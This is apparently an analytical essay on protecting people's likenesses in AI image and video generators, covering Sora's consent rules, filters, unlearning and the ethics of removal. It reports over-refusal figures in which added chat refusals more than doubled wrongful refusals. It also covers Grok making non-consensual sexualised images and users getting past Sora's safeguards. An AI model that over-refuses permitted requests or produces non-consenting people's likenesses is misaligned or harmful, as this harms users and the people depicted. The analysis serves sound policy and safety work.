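Sora, the video app that OpenAI launched on 30 September 2025, required permission before anyone could use a living person's likeness. Users could record their own face and voice as a "cameo", later renamed a "character", choose who could use it, and withdraw access at any time. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says the company also took measures to block depictions of public figures who hadn't made a cameo. Its *Sora 2 System Card* says it restricted uploads of all videos and of pictures showing photorealistic people.

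These rules didn't cover the dead, who can't make a cameo. Users soon made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store (Biometric Update, *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*). In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of King and agreed that other estates could ask for the same. Its joint statement with King's estate said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" (Graves, 2025, *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*). It wasn't clear how OpenAI would decide who counted as a public or historical figure, or whether every family would have to make its own request (Fortune, 2025).

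The filters also failed to protect some living people. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards that month, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* describes a change from an opt-out policy for celebrities to an opt-in one. But OpenAI's policy for public figures was already opt-in at launch, so Cranston's case looks more like a failure to enforce the rule.

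By March 2026, users could also turn uploaded photographs of family and friends into videos. They first had to declare that the people shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos than to those made with characters. But a dishonest user could have made the declaration about Newton's cousin without her knowledge.

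OpenAI said it was closing Sora to narrow its focus and save computing power, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported, so the closure doesn't show whether Sora's consent system worked. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and developer access was due to end on 24 September.

The Sora model may return under another owner. In October, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), citing American press reports, described talks to give Sora to a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. The two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would get the weights. If it did, it would have to rebuild the consent records and filters or obtain them separately, because they were part of OpenAI's service, whereas an edit to the weights would have transferred with the model.

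### Other companies' rules

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, limits a kind of picture. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Reuters reporters found the following month that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised pictures, even when told that the person hadn't agreed.

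Removing named people from Grok's weights would have done little to protect most of the victims, because users supplied photographs of them. Like the EU's ban on nudification apps, xAI's rule covers everyone, but it doesn't help someone who objects to a fake image of them fully dressed at a rally they never attended.

Google and Midjourney have used filters too. Google's developer documentation has listed a safety filter for photorealistic celebrities and a setting that stops its generators from drawing people. Tom's Guide reports that Google designed its video generator Veo 3 to avoid celebrity likenesses. Midjourney blocked prompts naming Joe Biden or Donald Trump in March 2024, before that year's US presidential election.

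None of these companies appears to have said that it removes individuals from a model's weights on request. OpenAI comes closest in the Images 2.5 system card, where it says it filters its training data to reduce personal information. This filtering happens before training and isn't a response to one person's request. A company could be editing its models without announcing it, but there is no public evidence of this.

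Companies may have a technical reason to avoid such edits. Most methods for removing names were designed for diffusion models like Stable Diffusion. GPT-4o isn't a diffusion model, and it generates images with the same network that answers questions in ChatGPT. An edit that weakened the network's response to Newton's name might also make ChatGPT worse at discussing her films, whereas a filter on images wouldn't affect those answers.

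### David Mayer and other namesakes

Filters can also harm people who never requested one. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon fixed it. Users found several other names that caused the same error. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose.

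A hard-coded block matches a string of letters, so it affects everyone with the same name. For example, ChatGPT couldn't discuss the theatre historian David Mayer or write the full name of the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild. The historian had previously had trouble travelling because a wanted militant had used his name as an alias.

A filter that interprets the whole prompt might be able to separate the two Steve McQueens, the actor and the film director, which neither a name block nor a simple edit to the model can do. If the actor's estate had objected but the director had not, the language model that checks requests for ChatGPT Images could in principle refuse "Steve McQueen on a motorcycle in 1963" and allow "Steve McQueen directing on set in 2013".

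The David Mayer error was also easy to notice and fix. ChatGPT stopped mid-sentence, users complained, and OpenAI took the name off the list. After a bad edit to an image model, the director's face might come out slightly wrong without any error message, and most users would assume it was one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

### The cost of refusing too much

OpenAI's figures from 2025 show how stronger filtering affects other users. The company tested GPT-4o's image generation first with automatic checks on prompts and pictures, and then with the chat model also able to refuse. It measured how often the system produced a forbidden picture and how often it refused an acceptable request. The figures below cover all of OpenAI's content rules, not only those about real people.

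| Source of the test prompts | Forbidden pictures, before → after adding chat refusals | Acceptable requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automated attempts to break the rules | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Prompts reflecting real-world use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

With the human testers' prompts, the extra layer prevented about a third of the remaining forbidden pictures but more than doubled wrongful refusals. Both the increase and the benefit were small for prompts like those of ordinary users. Developers who edit weights face a similar trade-off, but a wrongly refused user can at least rephrase the request or go to another service.

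Filters that examine faces also make mistakes about appearance. To prevent users from editing photographs of children, OpenAI used a classifier that labeled people in pictures as adults or children. It correctly identified only 77.6% of photorealistic adults, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. The filter could therefore have stopped a young-looking adult from editing her own photograph.

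### Checking faces against a list

A service could compare every generated face with the faces of people who have opted out. This would catch Newton however the user had obtained her likeness, whether by name, description or photograph. But the chance of blocking somebody else grows with the list. If the recogniser's false match rate is $f$ and the list contains $K$ people, the chance that an unrelated face matches at least one of them is roughly

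$$1-(1-f)^K$$

With 10,000 people on the list and a false match rate of one in a million, the filter would block about 1% of unrelated faces. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would block 63%. These estimates treat the comparisons as independent and ignore differences between demographic groups. A service could reduce wrongful blocks by checking faces only when the user had named a person or uploaded a picture of one, but it would then miss some likenesses produced from descriptions.

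The list also requires people to give the company more information about themselves. According to Biometric Update, YouTube asks for a government identity document and a video selfie from people who use its system for detecting likenesses in videos. A private person who wants fewer companies to have images of her face may not welcome this.

A consent system can help lookalikes because the service can identify who is logged in. It can let a woman who resembles Newton use her own face after she proves her identity, and it can let Newton use hers even if it blocks everyone else from using Newton's face. An edit to the weights would remove that option for both women.

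### Do edits last?

A developer may remove a person from a model and then accidentally bring them back by training it further. Companies often continue to train a model after release to improve its pictures or teach it new subjects. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with MACE and found that some of them returned after the edited model was trained on pictures that seemed unrelated.

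The geometry of names suggests one way this could happen. The simplest edit to Newton's encoded name, $W'=W+u\,n^\top$, also moves the output for another person's name $m$ by $(n\cdot m)\,u$, where $u$ is the change meant for Newton. If later training on ordinary pictures of that person repairs the damage, the smallest repair is

$$W''=W'-(n\cdot m)\,u\,m^\top$$

Both names have length 1, so the output for Newton is now

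$$W''n=Wn+\big(1-(n\cdot m)^2\big)\,u$$

If the cosine between the names is 0.6, repairing how the model shows the other person undoes 36% of Newton's removal, even without any pictures of Newton. If the edit had protected the other person from the start, there would be nothing to repair, so reducing spillover might also make removal more durable. But spillover can't fully explain why removed concepts come back. Real training changes many layers at once, and some of the concepts MACE removed came back even though it is designed to protect other concepts.

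Further training can make a model able to generate a removed person again. For a company that controls its own model, this is mainly a maintenance problem. After each update, it would have to repeat the removal tests, including for people removed years earlier, and redo the edit for anyone the model could generate again. Recalculating the edit might take only seconds, but generating and checking the test pictures would take longer. Once a company has released the weights, other people can train their own copies, which the company can't test or repair.

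Facchiano and colleagues argue that developers should clean the weights before releasing a model, because a user who has the weights can avoid a filter. They describe their own calculated edit as irreversible and well suited to open models. At full strength, the edit deletes whatever the chosen matrix did with the target's direction. This is irreversible in the narrow sense that nobody could work out the deleted part from that matrix alone, but further training can put something new there.

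A user with the weights and a few photographs can also teach the model a face. DreamBooth, a method that Google researchers published in 2022, taught diffusion models new subjects from about three to five pictures. It works for people the model has never learned, so it could also work for people an edit has removed. An edit can at most put Newton in the same position as her cousin, whose face the model never learned.

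An edit would still stop a casual user from getting Newton's face in seconds, and most people who type a celebrity's name into a downloaded generator won't collect photographs and train a model. But it would do little to protect her from someone determined to humiliate her.

### Where each one fits

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use a filter to respond to the circumstances of each request. OpenAI said it dropped its blanket block on public figures partly to allow more educational, historical, satirical and political uses. A company can use a filter to try to distinguish a satirist's request from a fraudster's, which it can't do by editing the model. It can also change the filter's rules quickly, as OpenAI did for King, and allow depictions of a person again if they change their mind.

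A downloadable model is harder to protect because anyone running it can leave out the developer's filter. Editing the main weights before release is the only measure discussed here that would be present in every official copy. The developer would need to settle the list of people to remove before release, since later requests could affect only new versions. It would also have to accept some spillover into how other people are shown, which no user could appeal against.

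The method that Shivam and colleagues propose for hosted services falls between filtering requests and editing the model. It changes the encoded prompt while the service generates an image, and the company can turn it on or off for each target person without keeping a separate edited model. The stored data for each person takes about 925 kilobytes, so a list of 10,000 people would need roughly 9 gigabytes. In principle, a service could turn off the correction for Newton when she was logged in.

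Filters and edits together can cover some of the gaps in each. An edit to Newton's name mostly covers the older spelling too, which a simple name filter would miss. A check on uploads can block a photograph of Newton, which an edit to her name would not affect. For portrait apps, the developer could also edit the encoder that processes the photographs.

If a filter missed 5% of requests for Newton and the edited model still drew her in 5% of cases, only 0.25% of requests would produce her face, assuming the failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because an unusual description could get past both. Using both also combines their harms to other people, since the filter could refuse one prompt for a namesake and the edited model could distort the namesake's face on the next. A hosted service whose filter already works well would therefore gain little from editing, and should first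 test how much the edit harms images of people the model should still be able to draw.

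## Who should be removable, and who bears the cost?

Removing Thandiwe Newton from an image generator can change how it shows people who made no such request, so hers needs a good reason. Preventing fraud isn't enough, because removal also stops pictures that fool nobody. The moral case depends partly on whether a picture can wrong her even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### Fakes that deceive nobody

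Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in terms of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures, videos or recordings of real people. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) argues that whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. On this view, an objection can be enough to make a deepfake wrong, and a pornographic one wrongs the woman it shows even if only she and its maker ever see it.

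De Ruiter argues for a right to digital self-representation, which forbids realistic footage that shows people in ways they would object to but doesn't let them control everything others show of them. The argument draws partly on Kant, who held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means to an end. It also draws on the fact that other people recognise us and form their idea of us through our faces and voices, which makes it hard to disown a moving picture of one's own face. A woman whose face had appeared in a fake sex video told a reporter that she desperately wanted to say "That's not me!"

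A fake can also do harm when nobody believes it. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) retell a story about Lyndon Johnson that they think is almost certainly untrue. In the story, Johnson wants to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, knowing that no one will believe it, so that the man will have to deny it. A video would put far more pressure on the opponent to respond. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, the harm of having to say something one had every right not to say. Labelling the video "made with AI" wouldn't prevent it.

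Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, goes further and argues that a pornographic fake wrongs its subject even if its maker never shares it and the subject never discovers it. He compares such cases to a forged cheque. If Ann owes Ben £50 and Ben forges her signature on a cheque for that amount, he gets only what she owes him, but he has still wronged her, because only she had the authority to sign. He argues that people have similar authority over whether anyone uses their face to generate a performance. He accepts that some readers won't share his intuition about private fakes.

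That disagreement affects how much Newton can reasonably ask for. Takedown laws cover pictures that somebody has shared, not those that stay on their maker's computer. If Kirkpatrick is right, Newton has a complaint about these private pictures too, and only a filter or an edit to the model could prevent them.

But these arguments are about making pictures without permission, and removal also stops pictures the person would permit. De Ruiter and Kirkpatrick approve of using the technology to restore the voices of people who have lost their speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Both also mention films that make actors look younger. An actor whose likeness a developer had removed from a model couldn't use that model for such a film, even if she wanted to.

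### Satire, history and power

In 2018 the comedian Jordan Peele made a video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. Partway through, Peele appeared on screen speaking the words, and he warned viewers not to trust everything they see online. The same year, a speech company synthesised the address that John F. Kennedy was on his way to give in Dallas when he was killed. Removing Obama and Kennedy from the generators people use would prevent work like this as well as fraud.

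Bogen and colleagues point out a similar problem in copyright law, which often permits parody. None of the unlearning methods they describe can distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones, and courts also find this difficult.

The moral theories don't fully settle what to do about satire. If people have a right against any realistic footage they would object to, a politician could veto realistic satire by objecting. De Ruiter leaves the exact scope of the right to later work. Kirkpatrick allows people to paint a celebrity or draw a crude caricature without permission, because the artist interprets the subject, whereas an algorithm uses the subject's face as raw material. This distinction is hard to apply to an image generator. Suppose someone types "a cartoon of the prime minister as a goose". Nobody would mistake the result for something the prime minister did, but a model made it with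 features learned from photographs, which counts against it.

A general right to removal would also benefit powerful people more than others. A minister could disappear from a tool used by millions and still have official photographers and a press office. A rich businessman could pay lawyers to write to every developer, then commission flattering synthetic portraits from a private model. Their critics would lose an easy way to mock them.

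This objection has limits, since satirists can still draw by hand and nobody has a right to make a company produce a picture. It would be more serious if a few generators became the usual way to make pictures.

Protecting elections may be a weaker reason to remove politicians from models than it looks. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that the power of deepfakes to do major harm is "highly conditional" in liberal democracies with sophisticated mass media. He wrote before realistic fakes became as easy to make as they are now, so his doubts about their believability may be out of date. His argument also concerns harm to society rather than to the politician, who might still have to go on television to deny something absurd.

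### Private people, public figures, children and the dead

Newton's cousin, whom the public has never heard of, has the strongest claim to removal. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for synthetic pictures of her, and she has no press office to correct them. Rini and Cohen expect the most troubling cases to involve people such as jealous colleagues, former partners and bored teenagers. They describe an experiment in which people watched faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Some signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. A fake could therefore make a private person doubt her own memory.

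Unfortunately, removing her also puts lookalikes at risk, because the developer has to edit a region of faces and not just a name.

Whether a public figure can be removed should depend on their role. The public has a strong interest in criticising a minister's conduct, and a weaker one in having new pictures of an actor. For most officials, restricting certain kinds of picture would work better than removal. A rule could forbid sexual pictures and realistic fakes of events that never happened, while allowing satire. A company could apply such a rule with a filter.

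Children need different treatment because young children can't decide for themselves whether to be removed. A parent has to decide for them, and sometimes that parent is the person making or sharing the pictures. An edit based on photographs of a child at six may not work when the child is sixteen, so the family would have to keep sending new photographs. A general block on realistic pictures of identifiable children would avoid building a collection of their faces, but it would sometimes block pictures of young-looking adults too. If a developer does remove a particular child, the child should be able to reverse the decision as an adult.

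De Ruiter would ask a dead person's next of kin, who usually know best what the person wanted. Relatives sometimes disagree, especially when a lot of money is involved, and some people have no surviving relatives. Salvador Dalí had none and left his estate to Spain, so a Spanish foundation approved the synthetic Dalí that greets visitors to a museum in Florida. The actor Robin Williams made this decision himself in his will, which bars commercial use of his voice and image until 25 years after his death.

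A time limit like his would make sense for removals too. A family's grief and its knowledge of the person's wishes fade over generations, while historians' interest may not. Without a limit, a dictator's great-grandchildren could decide whether a history teacher may show him giving a speech.

### Who pays

The spillover tests suggest that removing someone from a model may also harm people who look like that person, without their knowledge. If Newton's authority over her face justifies removing it, a stranger with nearly the same face has equal authority over her own, including the authority to let a generator use it. Newton's claim is slightly stronger, because a humiliating fake wrongs her, while the stranger loses only a service. That loss is small for someone who wanted a holiday portrait. But if a woman with ALS wants to keep speaking in a synthetic version of her own voice, and she sounds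 like someone the developer has removed, the edit might give her a stranger's voice for the rest of her life.

A real person used as a replacement could suffer even more. Kirkpatrick imagines a program that picks its victims at random, so that the maker of the fake never learns whom it shows. He thinks the victim could still have a complaint. The replacement is in a similar position, except that other people may well see the fake. She might have to deny a humiliating video that was meant to show Newton. Developers can reduce this risk by using a synthetic face or a volunteer's.

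The applicant has to give up some of the privacy she wants to protect. Newton's cousin has to send a photograph of her face to a company that may never have had one. This problem is older than image generators. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate pictures so that it could recognise and remove copies posted by others.

Asking applicants for fewer photographs can require keeping more data about everyone else. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only one photograph per request, but builds a separate record of every person in the training data before anyone applies. To remove someone, the system deletes their record and briefly retrains the model, which is up to 54.8 times faster than retraining from scratch. Fan and colleagues treat the records as privacy-sensitive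 and acknowledge that deleting one doesn't prove the model has forgotten the person. They tested the system on classifiers, which predict things such as someone's age group, so it may not work for a generator.

Somebody also has to keep a list of the removed people, if only to repeat the edit when a new version of the model comes out. The list could include people hiding from violent former partners and people who have already been victims of fakes. Keeping it confidential may not be enough to protect them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that edited weights can reveal whom a developer has removed.

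Developers pay mainly for testing, because the edit that removes a person may take only seconds. A large company could easily generate thousands of test pictures for each request, but a volunteer who publishes a small model might not be able to. A strict duty to remove people from models could therefore leave image generation to the largest companies.

### Is this privacy?

Researchers often present unlearning as a way to honour a right to privacy, but whether it does depends on the person's complaint. If someone objects that a developer trained on her photographs without asking, Bogen and colleagues say suppression might not be a relevant remedy. Suppression may even require the developer to keep the information being suppressed.

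If Newton objects to fake pictures of herself, suppression may be what she wants. Bogen and colleagues suspect the same of many people who ask for unlearning. They compare suppression to a 2019 ruling in which the CJEU required Google to remove links from the European versions of its search engine, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Google also had to prevent European users from reaching the links through a name search, or at least "seriously discourage" them. An edit that stops only casual users might meet such a standard.

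*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by contrast, argues that a developer can satisfy the right to be forgotten by making personal data anonymous, without deleting it, and proposes protecting the data before training starts. This might work for a hospital's statistics, but it is harder to see how it would work for a generator that learns to connect names with faces. Making Newton's portraits anonymous would mean changing her face or breaking its link to her name, and users could still upload a photograph of her.

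Deletion doesn't guarantee privacy for everyone, either. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks that can threaten the people whose data remains, even when the developer retrains the model perfectly without the deleted data.

In 2024 Bogen and colleagues doubted that unlearning would improve much soon. Newer methods score better on the celebrity test, but most still only suppress what a model draws. Developers should therefore tell applicants that the model will rarely draw them, not that their likeness has been removed from it.

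### A fair procedure

The company could make the first decision, as Google does with search results, and a regulator or court could hear complaints. The company should normally agree to an ordinary adult's request if she proves her identity and the tests show little harm to others. Somebody outside the company should review a senior official's request and consider whether a narrower rule about fake photographs would be enough. Regulators would also have to define reasonable effort. Bogen and colleagues suggest judging the steps a developer took rather than demanding perfect results.

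Before releasing an edit, the developer should test it on the people it is most likely to harm. These include namesakes, colleagues, relatives who agree to help and, from a large pool of volunteers, those who look most like the removed person. The developer should compare the model's pictures of each person before and after the edit, and report the worst results as well as the average. The regulator should set the limit on acceptable damage in advance, or the developer will be tempted to choose one that its edit already meets.

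The company should publish how many people it has removed, what it tested and how much damage it found. It should name the officials it has removed, because voters have a reason to know which politicians a popular tool can't draw. It should keep private people's names secret and, if it plans to publish the weights, warn them that their names may not stay secret.

People who look like a removed person can't complain about an edit they don't know about. A service could show a notice whenever an edit may have changed someone's face, with a way to request a review. But the notice would also reveal to anyone who uploaded a photograph of Newton's cousin that she, or someone very like her, had asked to be removed. It would be safer to put the same complaint button under every portrait and have staff check whether an edit was responsible.

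To undo a mistaken removal, the developer needs the original weights and a separate record of each edit. It could then recalculate the model without that removal and test it again. The original weights can still draw everyone on the list, so the developer would have to guard them closely. If it had already published the edited weights, it could publish a corrected version, but people would keep using the old one until they replaced it.
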